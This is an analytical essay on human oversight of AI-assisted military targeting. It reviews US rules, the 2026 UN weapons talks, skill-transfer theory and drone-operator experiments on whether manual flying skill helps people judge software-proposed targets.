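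That fail-safe is the only requirement in these American texts that might call for manual skill. The operator needs to have practised flying if "manual control" means flying a damaged drone home by stick, but not if it means switching off automatic fire and choosing targets from a list. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it regards supervision as a condition of using these weapons widely, not as a reason to hold them back.

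The Senate provisions are not yet law. As of 17 November, the House and Senate still had to agree on a common text and pass it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of a dispute over total defence spending. Democrats wrote most of the weapons language and are due to take control of both chambers in the next Congress, so that language could return even if this bill fails.

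### An international instrument without a settled legal force

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At the convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

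The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", according to the Turkish news channel Anews. But the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The convention's members decide by consensus, so even that majority could not impose a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

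The experts also lack an agreed definition of the weapons in question, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March. National policies leave them plenty of room to disagree about the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's 2024 policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

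Britain uses the campaigners' phrase and the United States does not, but both policies depend on what is "appropriate", so a British and an American officer could approve the same arrangement. There is a practical case for a flexible word, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision. But an operator cannot tell from it whether two minutes per target is enough.

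The ICRC takes a firmer position. In its statement after the conference, it regretted the lack of a mandate for a binding treaty and urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. The first ban makes sense for operators, because no training can prepare them to supervise a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee. The second would stop militaries from relying on autonomous weapons to judge whether someone is a fighter or a civilian.

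Neither ban would apply when a person approves each attack on software's advice. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further human intervention, and pressing "confirm" is an intervention. A government could therefore avoid strict rules by adding a confirmation button to a weapon that otherwise does everything itself. To close that gap, the experts would have to specify how much thought and information an intervention must involve. Governments have so far answered that question only with the word "appropriate".

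### Time, records and software outside the rules

None of the American texts sets a minimum time for a decision. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period that commanders and operators intended, which limits how long the weapon runs but not how fast the person must answer. A supervising operator must have a chance to stop an attack, but nobody has specified how many seconds that means, and a single figure would be hard to defend for both a rocket attack and a parked truck. The Pentagon could still require each service to measure how long trained operators need to spot a wrong target, and then set the pace of requests accordingly. The new targeting doctrine instead favors speed, and predicts that AI will shorten the time from detection to attack and "increase the tempo of operations".

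The rules also barely cover much of the software that shapes an operator's choice. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that compiles target lists at a headquarters may fall outside it even when people attack everything on the list. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called that a "big change". The Washington research institute CSIS goes further in *Defining Autonomy*, arguing that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring much more of the targeting process under review, but officials would have to decide which of a headquarters' many programs are weapons.

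Record-keeping can be weak even where the rules apply. The directive requires the services to monitor weapons after fielding for changes that call for new tests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, as a 2021 Pentagon memo recommends. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not show how common the problem is.

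The Senate committee would add a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An operator's rejection of a wrong target might be recorded there as a near miss, if somebody reported it. But neither the directive nor the committee's provisions, as the Arms Control Association describes them, explicitly require a record of how often each operator rejects the software's proposals, how long she takes, or whether she was right. If an operator approves 400 proposals in a row, the software may have been right every time, or she may have stopped checking after the first fifty. Her commander could find out by comparing her answers with what was actually at each location, or by including known errors in her training, but no rule requires him to do either.

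## Why a manual skill might or might not carry over: theories of skill

The American rules largely let each service decide who is fit to approve attacks. A service that prefers people who can fly assumes that their skill carries over to a job that involves almost no flying. Psychologists have argued about such assumptions since 1901, and their theories support some versions of this one much better than others.

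### Shared elements

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. They rejected teachers' long-held belief that Latin and geometry strengthened the mind for any later work. In one experiment they had people practise guessing the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. People got better at judging rectangles, but most improved less on other shapes. An element could be a habit as general as remembering that one tends to guess too low.

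It is hard to say what counts as an element. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, warns that it is circular to infer which elements two tasks share from the fact that a skill carried over between them. How alike two tasks look does not reliably predict how much transfer they produce.

Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, offered a more exact unit, the production rule, which has the form "if this, then do that". For example, if the goal is to form the plural of an English noun, then say the noun plus "s". A more specific rule produces "men" from "man". *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (Singley and Anderson, 1989) treats such rules as the elements that tasks share. Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate the use of three text-editing programs. Some rules applied to all three, some to two and some to only one, so they could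 count the overlap and predict how much knowing one program would help with the next. According to the National Academies, the results strongly supported their predictions.

In *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), Taatgen points out that shared rules predicted only 33 percent transfer between line-by-line text editors and a full-screen one, while people achieved 62 percent. He proposes smaller elements that very different tasks could share, such as comparing two pieces of information, whatever they are about. The evidence for such distant transfer is mixed. One experiment found that training on a memory task raised scores on a reasoning test, but several attempts to replicate the result failed.

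A supporter of flight school could cite Taatgen's theory, since a pilot and a screen operator both compare a shape on video with a remembered truck. But most adults have compared things all their lives and may gain little from more practice. Taatgen describes a similar case in arithmetic, where extra practice at simple sums helped little with longer ones, perhaps because the people tested could already add well.

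### Producing and judging

A pilot produces a flight path, while a reviewer judges a proposal that software has produced. Anderson's theory predicts little transfer between producing and judging because the two tasks use different rules, even when they draw on the same facts.

Researchers tested this with the programming language LISP by having some people practise writing instructions and others practise working out what given instructions would do. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) reports that people became much better at whichever task they had practised. However, in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*, Pennington et al. (1995) found substantially more transfer than the shared rules predicted. They attributed the extra transfer to people's richer factual knowledge of the language. If the same holds for flying, a pilot's knowledge of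 aircraft and sensors should carry over to work at a screen more readily than routines for using the stick.

The National Academies also cite an experiment closer to aviation, in which people who trained to recognise correct flight paths became better at recognising them but no better at producing them. Flight school would have to work in the opposite direction, with practice in producing flight paths improving recognition, so this result suggests only that the two can be separate skills.

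### Skills that become automatic

The psychologist Paul Fitts, later writing with Michael Posner, divided the learning of a skill into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do and pay attention to each step. They sometimes talk themselves through it, according to a motor-learning text from Human Kinetics. In the associative stage, they remove errors and stop talking themselves through the steps. In the autonomous stage, they perform the skill with little thought and keep improving gradually. A pilot at this stage corrects for a gust without deciding to, and may struggle to explain how.

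Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, drew a related distinction between three kinds of behaviour in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour consists of smooth movements made without conscious control, and people cannot describe the information that guides these movements. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored rule, which they can usually report. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to set a goal and use a mental model of the system to predict what each possible action would do.

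A reviewer can treat the same information on a screen in a rule-based or a knowledge-based way. An operator might follow a rule and approve every target with a confidence score above 90 percent. Or she might ask what the score measures and why the software could be confident and wrong, for instance because it was trained on few examples of ambulances. Rasmussen illustrates the danger of relying on rules with testimony from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew had still been trying to determine which procedure to follow, though nobody had written one for what was happening. A reviewer with a good checklist could similarly miss a wrong target if the software failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

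Mary Cummings added expert judgment as a fourth level to Rasmussen's three. In *Man versus machine or man + machine?* (2014), she says skill-based behaviour is the best candidate for automation if the sensors are good enough. Engineers are therefore likely to automate a pilot's stick-and-rudder skills first and leave the judgment to the operator. Pilots also use rules and knowledge while they fly, and Rasmussen stresses that his levels interact. Former pilots may therefore make good reviewers, but the classification gives no reason to think that their manual skill is the cause.

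### The two jobs compared

The attack on the truck at the edge of the wood can be broken into elements in the same spirit.

| Element | Flying the attack by hand | Judging a recommended target |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the drone's path with the stick | Constant | Absent unless automation fails |
| Reading height, speed and distance from moving video | Constant | Useful if the screen shows video |
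| Recognising a truck from above | Needed | Needed |
| Noticing civilians nearby | Needed | Needed |
| Applying the rules of engagement | Needed | Needed |
| Knowing which mistakes the software tends to make | Not needed | Needed |
| Deciding whether to reject a label that already looks plausible | Not needed | Needed |

The elements both jobs certainly need are recognition, noticing and knowledge of the rules, and an image analyst who has never flown could have practised all three. Reading motion from video is the only shared element that hand flying specifically trains. The list is rough, and someone who divided the work differently would find a different overlap. It also doesn't weight the elements by importance, and noticing civilians may matter more than everything else combined.

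Interviews with Patriot crews suggest that the right-hand column is realistic. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators and identified six key skills: using the crew's resources well, making decisions, interpreting information, staying aware of the situation, operating the system and remaining vigilant. Steering and aiming were not among them. Patriot crews do not fly their missiles by hand, so the interviews cannot show whether a skilled pilot would do the job better.

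The soldiers also ranked eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. On average, they ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works highest and automation bias near the bottom. The air-defence technicians among them worried more about automation bias than the others did. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that people who know the system better see that danger more clearly, but the groups were too small to test this.

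### More skill needed, less practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the people who remain in charge of automated factories and power plants. She argued that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave operators the hard parts, which they then rarely practise.

Her clearest example is an operator taking over manual control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Timing fades without practice, so a veteran who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice. Something has probably already gone wrong when the veteran takes over, so the job demands more skill than usual. The operator also has trouble telling whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. The same could happen to a former pilot who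 has supervised drones for two years and must suddenly fly one with a damaged wing.

Decisions also suffer when an operator has no time to learn what is happening before acting. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once must rely on minimal information. An operator who receives a target request every two minutes, each from a different street, is always in that position.

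Bainbridge's point about monitoring is the hardest part of her argument to answer. People cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which almost nothing happens. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more data than a person, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person monitoring it, who Bainbridge says has an "impossible task", can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgment was inadequate, that person's disagreement is weak evidence that the computer is wrong.

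Checking the software's decisions is not quite impossible in targeting, because armed forces often want software for its speed, and a person may still be better at recognising an ambulance. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and an operator with 30 requests an hour is in a similar position. But she also held that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback about whether it was effective. A reviewer who never learns whether the "truck" was a truck repeats the task without that feedback.

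If Anderson's theory is right, such repetition could even do harm. A rule grows stronger each time it succeeds, and an exception reliably overrides a general rule only if people have used the exception often enough for it to come to mind in time. Suppose the software is right nine times in ten. The rule "if the shape fits the label, approve" then grows stronger with almost every request, while "if there is a red cross on the roof, reject" stays weak. The operator would get faster at approving but no better at catching mistakes.

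Bainbridge also reported a concern that the monitors of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were perhaps still relying on skills their successors would never acquire. This may be the best theoretical argument for flight school. But running a plant by hand had taught those monitors both how it behaves and how to adjust it, and we can't tell from her argument whether the knowledge or the manual skill made them good monitors.

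### Predictions for the skill claim

If hand flying helps by training the eye, the theories predict a small and narrow benefit. A former pilot should be quicker to notice that an object labelled as a truck is too short or moves oddly, provided that the video resembles what the pilot saw while flying. The advantage should shrink with still images or unfamiliar camera angles, as it did when Thorndike and Woodworth's subjects moved to new shapes. Hand flying should not help the pilot recognise that a correctly labelled truck belongs to a hospital.

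There may also be quicker ways to train the eye. The National Academies describe an experiment in which novices matched experts at sorting photographs of male and female chicks after reading where to look and what shape to look for. People had thought this skill took many hours of visual practice. Instructors might teach reviewers to spot decoys in a similar way, although a photograph is easier to study than a shaky video.

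There is better support for the claim that manual experience helps because it teaches people about aircraft, sensors and battle. Pennington et al. found that factual knowledge carried over, and such knowledge is most useful when conditions change. In an early experiment that the National Academies recount, schoolchildren threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Some had heard an explanation of how water bends light, but at first they did no better than the rest. When the depth changed to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation corrected their aim quickly, while the others kept missing badly. By analogy, a reviewer who knows why a warm engine can look like a stove on a thermal camera should adapt better to a new battlefield than one who has only memorised examples.

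If former pilots outperform novices for this reason, the gap should close once the novices learn the same facts. A lecture would probably not be enough, because the National Academies found that abstract teaching without concrete examples rarely carries over.

Manual skill should transfer best if it matters only when automation fails, because the operator then has to do what the pilot practised. The practice must also be recent, according to Bainbridge's argument. An air force that wants this benefit would have to keep its operators flying, at least in a simulator. That practice would not help when the software flies normally but proposes the wrong target.

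### Review as signal detection

A person reviewing targets proposed by software can mistakenly approve a wrong target or reject a valid one. Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why reviewers differ in how often they make each mistake. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong targets from valid ones. The response threshold is how suspicious a target must look before the reviewer rejects it.

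The theory assumes that each target gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong targets give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If both curves have the same width, it can be calculated from two rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong targets rejected) − z(share of valid targets rejected)

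Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two groups apart.

If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 valid targets, or 45, and catches 30 percent of the errors, her d′ is −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. If she catches 80 percent at the same false-rejection rate, it is about 2.5. The last column of the table shows what happens if the weaker reviewer reaches 80 percent only by becoming more suspicious.

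| | Weaker reviewer | Stronger reviewer | Weaker reviewer, more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets caught | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Valid targets rejected | 45 | 45 | About 350 |
| Wrong approvals | 70 of 925 | 20 of 875 | 20 of about 570 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 7.6% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Without any review, 10 percent of the attacks would hit wrong targets, so the weaker reviewer removes less than a third of the errors. If she becomes more suspicious, she can catch as many wrong targets as the stronger reviewer, but she then rejects more than a third of the valid targets, which few commanders would tolerate for long. Even at her original threshold, 45 of her 75 rejections are mistaken. A commander who checked only her rejections might tell her to trust the software more, which would let more wrong targets through.

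In this model, the number of wrong approvals depends on how many wrong targets the software proposes, how sensitive the reviewer is and where she sets her threshold. Steering skill has no effect on what the software proposes. Experienced manual pilots might set a different threshold if they distrust machines, but rejecting more targets does not lower the proportion of wrong ones unless the reviewer has some ability to tell them from valid ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 5 percent at random would remove 5 wrong targets and 45 valid ones, and 10 percent of the remaining 950 would still be wrong. Steering skill therefore makes someone a better reviewer only if it raises sensitivity, as it would if years of reading video helped a pilot notice that an object labelled a truck was too short to be one.

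Sensitivity also depends on what the screen shows. If the reviewer sees only an outline and a label, a pilot's visual training doesn't help, and a sharper image might help every operator more than flight training would. A single d′ can also hide differences between kinds of error, since a former pilot might excel at spotting decoys but be no better than anyone else at spotting an outdated address.

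Calculating d′ requires knowing which targets were false, which is easy to arrange in an exercise and often impossible in war. A fair test of the skill claim would give former pilots and non-pilots the same mixture of valid and false targets and record how many of each they rejected. Counting only the errors they caught would give a high score to a pilot who rejected nearly everything.

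## Experiments on whether flying skill carries over to supervising drones

Few researchers have run a test like that. Most researchers who compared drone operators by training or background measured how well they steered, held a route or navigated, which is weak evidence of who would reject a wrong target. Two experiments did include software that proposed targets and was sometimes wrong.

### Student pilots checking a target recogniser

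Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, compared eight flight students, eight students of air traffic control and eight students of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. A simulated drone followed a preset route, so the students did not steer it. It photographed ground vehicles at 15 points along the route, and recognition software drew red boxes around those it classed as threats. Reynolds set the software to be right 80 percent of the time. The students accepted its choices or corrected them with a mouse, while also answering alerts about intruding aircraft and the drone's condition.

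| | Flight students | Air traffic control students | Human factors students | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images handled correctly | 97.5% | 91.1% | 98.0% | 0.10 |
| Seconds per image | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| Seconds to deal with an intruding aircraft | 8.9 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.26 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 26.9 | 45.9 | 41.8 | 0.053 |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.93 |

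The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if background had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold.

A student who accepted every choice would have been right about 80 percent of the time, so all three groups corrected many of the software's errors. The flight students did no better at this than the human factors students. The two groups' accuracy differed by half a percentage point, which is less than a tenth of an image out of 15. But with only eight people per group, the experiment had just a 46 percent chance of detecting true differences in accuracy as large as the ones Reynolds observed, so it can't establish that pilots and non-pilots judge equally well.

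The task also made little use of flying skill. The students looked at still images and could tell threats from other vehicles by colour, so being able to read height or speed from moving video didn't help them. Scores were near 98 percent, which left almost no room for anyone to do better. Reynolds did measure judgment, the outcome that matters most here, but only a kind that people could learn in a five-minute exercise. The flight students' low workload scores may mean that flying experience makes the job feel easier without making judgments more accurate, though the difference could also be due to chance.

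Each student did the task once in the loop, where the software waited for an answer, and once on the loop, where it went ahead after 15 seconds unless the student stepped in. Average accuracy was 95.5 percent in the loop and 95.6 percent on the loop. This is weak evidence that the two arrangements are equally safe, because the students needed less than four seconds for a typical image, so the deadline can rarely have mattered.

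### Practice that may have made novices worse at judging

In *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements*, Cummings, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared operators who did drone search tasks with and without skill-based training, which is practice in the low-level work that automation takes over. At the lowest level of automation, the operators searched the images themselves. At the highest, a recognition program showed them its best estimate of a possible target, which was occasionally wrong.

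The training did not affect how long the search took. But novices who had been trained and then used the automated search misclassified more targets, which Cummings and colleagues interpret as a tendency towards automation bias. If low-level practice improved target recognition, these novices should have misclassified fewer. Perhaps people who have just learned to do a job the laborious way are more willing to accept help with it. But the misclassifications may also include correct targets that the novices rejected, which would not be automation bias.

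More experienced operators made significantly fewer misclassifications when the program erred. This is the best experimental support for preferring veterans as drone supervisors, because the experiment measured judgment and the advantage appeared precisely when the software was wrong. It is weaker evidence for the value of manual skill, because researchers cannot assign experience at random, and experienced people may differ from novices in age, motivation or talent. Experience also brings knowledge of sensors and of how automation fails, as well as any manual skill. Since novices given only skill-based training made more errors, knowledge seems the more likely reason for the veterans' advantage. Cummings and colleagues fairly describe their overall results as mixed.

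### A flight through a damaged building

The Duke researchers who had questioned the value of flight-school skills tested it more directly. Their Humans and Autonomy Lab worked with the U.S. Office of Naval Research on an experiment in which people flew a small drone from a tablet. The manual interface had two joysticks, one for height and turning and one for moving forwards, backwards and sideways. With the supervisory interface, the operator placed points on a map and the drone flew between them by itself.

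One group learned the manual interface and used it in the test. Another learned only the supervisory interface and used that. A third learned both and used the supervisory interface in the test. This third group matters most for the skill claim. If manual practice helps people supervise, the third group should have done better than the second, which had never used the joysticks.

According to the Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Training Overview*, the course had six modules, each with a multiple-choice test, and practice flights such as circling a barrel. In a final check ride, trainees steered past obstacles and through gates to a control panel, reported what it showed and flew back. They could repeat the ride until they succeeded.

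For the test mission, researchers at Duke University told participants that an earthquake had partly destroyed a nuclear reactor. Participants had to fly a drone through the building, read a panel near the reactor and bring the drone back. After they had read the panel, the researchers played the sound of an explosion and changed the layout, so that participants had to find a different way out. The researchers planned to score the time in each direction, the accuracy of the reading, and crashes. These measure navigation and planning, with a little searching. The drone's software made no recommendations for the operator to judge.

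In the master's thesis *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, Kim (2018) reports that the supervisory-only group outperformed the manual group, as expected, but that people who had learned both manual and supervisory control performed surprisingly poorly. Kim concludes that additional training can degrade existing skills, which would be a case of negative transfer.

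*The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, a journal article by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, including Kim, is more cautious. People with the supervisory interface tended to complete the mission more often than people flying manually, but the difference was not statistically significant. Operators with both kinds of training were worse at choosing the right control action at the right time than operators with supervisory training alone.

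The thesis and the article almost certainly use the same data. They share an author, two kinds of interface and the training conditions, and the laboratory's website describes a single experiment. They should therefore count as one finding. At a workshop that the National Academies reported on in 2018, Cummings, another co-author of the article, described a "limited experiment" that was probably this one too. She said supervisory control helped under normal circumstances. After a simulated accident, she said, it could slow people down but was no worse than manual control.

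The lack of a statistically significant difference is unsurprising with so few participants. The Duke plan called for 36, or 12 per group. Even if 11 of 12 people in one group completed a mission and only 7 of 12 did in another, the difference would not be statistically significant (p is about 0.16 by Fisher's exact test). An experiment of this size could miss a real benefit of manual training as easily as a real harm.

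### How firm the harm from extra training is

The finding about badly timed actions comes from hidden Markov models. In such a model, an operator moves between a few states that nobody can observe directly, such as planning a route or inspecting the surroundings. Researchers fit the model to the recorded sequence of commands to estimate how likely the operator is to move from each state to each other state, and which commands are typical of each state. They can fit one model per group and compare the models.

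These models need a lot of data. One with five states has 20 separate probabilities of moving between states, plus those that describe the commands. Haibei Zhu, who worked on both the building study and the target-search study, later examined how much data is enough in *Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models* (2021). Using a large set of records from a video game, Zhu found that a minimum of 30 sequences could represent the whole population. If each participant in the Duke building contributed one sequence, a group of 12 would fall well short of that. The number is only a rough guide because it came from a different task, but it is a reason to treat the comparison of strategies as preliminary.

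One plausible cause of the poor result is mode confusion, in which a person acts as though the system were in a different mode. It is one of the subjects listed in Kim's thesis. An operator who has learned to push a joystick when the drone nears a wall may lose a second or two before remembering to place a new point on the map. Similarly, a pilot who is used to calling off an attack by steering away could be delayed when he has to find an abort button instead.

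Fatigue or chance could also explain the result. The people who learned both interfaces trained the longest and may have been more tired by the time of the test. They were paid $50, compared with $40 for manual training and $25 for supervisory training. Kim assigned people at random, but the groups were so small that one could easily have ended up with several weak navigators. Repeating the experiment with more people and a day's rest before the test would separate these possibilities.

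Even if the harm is real, it counts only against the idea that a short course of manual practice improves supervision in general. The experiment didn't test whether manual skill helps in a takeover, because after the explosion the automation still worked and the operators kept the supervisory interface. They needed to understand the new layout and plan another route, but no one had to use a joystick. A brief course on a tablet is also not equivalent to years in a cockpit, where a pilot learns much more than how to move the controls.

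### Pilots who noticed the drift

*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) reports an experiment for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration with 16 pilots, who had between 73 and 3,000 flight hours, and 16 people who had never flown. Each participant supervised a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. For half of each group, the drone followed its route automatically. The other half entered headings and altitudes by clicking buttons, a condition Williams calls manual, though nobody used a joystick.

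The drone started out pointing about three degrees left of its course and would have missed the next waypoint by 0.8 miles without a correction. Every pilot who was entering headings corrected the error, but several non-pilots did not, and the pilots stayed significantly closer to the route on both legs that Williams analysed. On the second leg they also stayed closer to it than the autopilot did, which used a simple rule for when to turn.

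This is the clearest advantage for pilots in any of these experiments, and it did not come from manual skill. The pilots seem to have been quicker to act when the aircraft was not where it should be. A targeting operator could use the same habit to check whether a truck is really at the address the software gives. The result fits one version of the claim, that flying is useful for the knowledge it provides. However, Williams measured how well people held a route, and he could not tell whether flight training caused the difference or whether people who become pilots are more attentive to begin with. The pilots were also older on average, and more of them were men.

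When the automation flew the route, the pilots' advantage disappeared. They were no better than non-pilots at calling out nearby aircraft or, contrary to Williams's expectation, at estimating the direction of their starting point. One pilot missed an approaching aircraft after zooming the map in to one mile to follow the route more exactly. The effort to fly precisely had taken attention away from the rest of the scene, as steering a dive by hand does.

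Williams also made the heading control fail during the flight. Among the eight pilots who had no sound in their control station, three noticed the drift and pressed the recovery button before the visual warning appeared. No one else did, including the pilots who expected an audible alarm. Some participants had clearly spotted the problem but waited with the cursor over the button until the warning came. Williams reports a significant difference across the four groups, but it depends on three people. Comparing only the pilots and non-pilots without sound, three out of eight against none out of eight, gives a p of 0.2. The result is still worth following up because it suggests that a warning system can discourage people from acting on what they have already seen.

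### Landings, gamers and taking over by hand

Some research has measured steering itself. In 2002, Schreiber, Lyon and others at the Air Force Research Laboratory studied how earlier flying experience affects learning to operate the Predator, a large American drone. Ten years later, Williams cited their report among the work on whether drone pilots need experience in crewed aircraft, a question he still called "unresolved".

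Blitch (2012), in *Implications for automation assistance in unmanned aerial system operator training*, also used the Air Force's simulator to teach people a series of basic Predator manoeuvres. Half of them had automated support on some of the manoeuvres, and this group performed worse in a later test on an unfamiliar landing. This supports the claim that manual skill matters when a person must take over, but the test measured only steering.

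People can also acquire such skill without flying an aircraft. *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014) describes a 2009 study by McKinley, McIntire and Funke that compared video-game players with military pilots. The players did as well as the pilots or significantly better on a simulated Predator landing, a warship command task, and a test of perception and processing. The landing tested steering, and the other tasks were closer to supervision, but none was equivalent to reviewing proposed targets in an attack.

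The comparison shows only that pilots' particular experience gave them no advantage on these tasks. It does not show that manual skill is useless, because regular players also have some manual skill from many hours of coordinating hand and eye in front of a screen. To find out whether manual skill matters, researchers would need to add a third group that had neither flown nor played, or compare players of slow strategy games with players of fast shooting games. Pagan and colleagues add that the study did not establish which abilities explained the players' results.

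### Accident counts and their confounds

The armed forces have run a sort of natural experiment by staffing their drones differently. Qualified pilots operated the Predator, while the U.S. Army gave its smaller Shadow to enlisted soldiers with no aviation experience. Pagan and colleagues put the cost of training a pilot at $1 million, before any training on the drone. The Shadow course took ten weeks and cost about a third as much. Citing a 2004 study, they report that drones flown by pilots had significantly more mishaps involving human factors than those flown by enlisted operators.

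They suggest negative transfer as a possible cause. Pilots learn to rely on the sound and motion of their aircraft, which a ground station doesn't provide. A 2005 analysis fits this idea. It linked human-factors mishaps with the Predator to instruments, sensory feedback and attention fixed on one thing, and those with the Shadow to poor written procedures, training, overconfidence and teamwork.

But the Predator and the Shadow differed in more than their crews. They are different aircraft, with different equipment and missions, and they belonged to different services. Badly designed controls would cause accidents whoever used them. Comparing the proportion of mishaps that involve human error also makes the operators of a drone with frequent engine failures look better, because mechanical accidents make up more of its total. The recorded causes may also depend on who was flying. Williams reports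 a suggestion from the 2005 analysis that Air Force pilots were more likely to notice that sensory information was missing, because they knew what a cockpit provides. A fair comparison would put pilots and enlisted operators in charge of the same drone on the same missions. These counts also concern damaged aircraft, so they are evidence about control of the vehicle and would not include a case where a crew attacked the wrong house but brought the drone home intact.

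### What experts think the job needs

Pagan and colleagues also compared two earlier surveys in which naval experts rated the abilities that each job requires. The experts considered 42 abilities important for drone pilots and 67 important for student pilots of crewed aircraft. Thirty-eight abilities were on both lists, about 90 percent of those on the drone list. This overlap is a weak argument for recruiting pilots, because the shared abilities include decision-making, attention, dependability and written comprehension, which many other jobs also demand. Hand-eye coordination, control precision and manual dexterity were rated important only for crewed aircraft.

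These ratings agree with the interviews in which Patriot crews did not include steering and aiming among their key skills. The ratings are opinions about current jobs, so they cannot show that an ability improves performance. Still, people who knew the work did not name manual skill as important for drone pilots when given the chance.

The Army's experience suggests which skills operators without a flying background may lack. Sticha, Howse and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying Critical Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills for Unmanned Aircraft System Operators*, asked drone operators and helicopter pilots about the skills that Shadow crews need when they work with armed helicopters. They identified 20 of the initial 25 skills as critical for training, meaning that new graduates had not mastered them and that failure would endanger the mission or the people on it.

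One of these skills is keeping a munition's path clear of other aircraft. In a joint attack, the drone crew may also have to identify a target, request fire, mark the target with a laser and hand it over to the helicopter. A helicopter pilot would already know much of this, which is an advantage over a new Shadow operator. But people can acquire this tactical knowledge without learning to fly.

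## How manual and cognitive skills fade when automation does the work

Bainbridge warned that people who only monitor a machine lose the skill they need to take over from it. Psychologists use the term "skill decay" for the loss of a trained skill through lack of practice. Most of the evidence on automation comes from airline pilots, who leave much of each flight to computers but must still be able to land without them.

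### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for American carriers and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All of them said they had once received considerable training in flying by hand on "raw data", meaning the basic instruments without a flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director.

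In a NASA simulator, the pilots first followed a programmed route with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand without it. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. Few pilots left the correct path on the approach, and those who did noticed quickly and broke off the landing. They had more trouble in the climb that follows an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-flying skills were largely intact but rusty, which slightly understates the pilots' trouble in the climb.

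The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route. Fifteen of the 16 still knew how to tune the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of the flight. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

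Finally, the researchers made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have alerted the crew.

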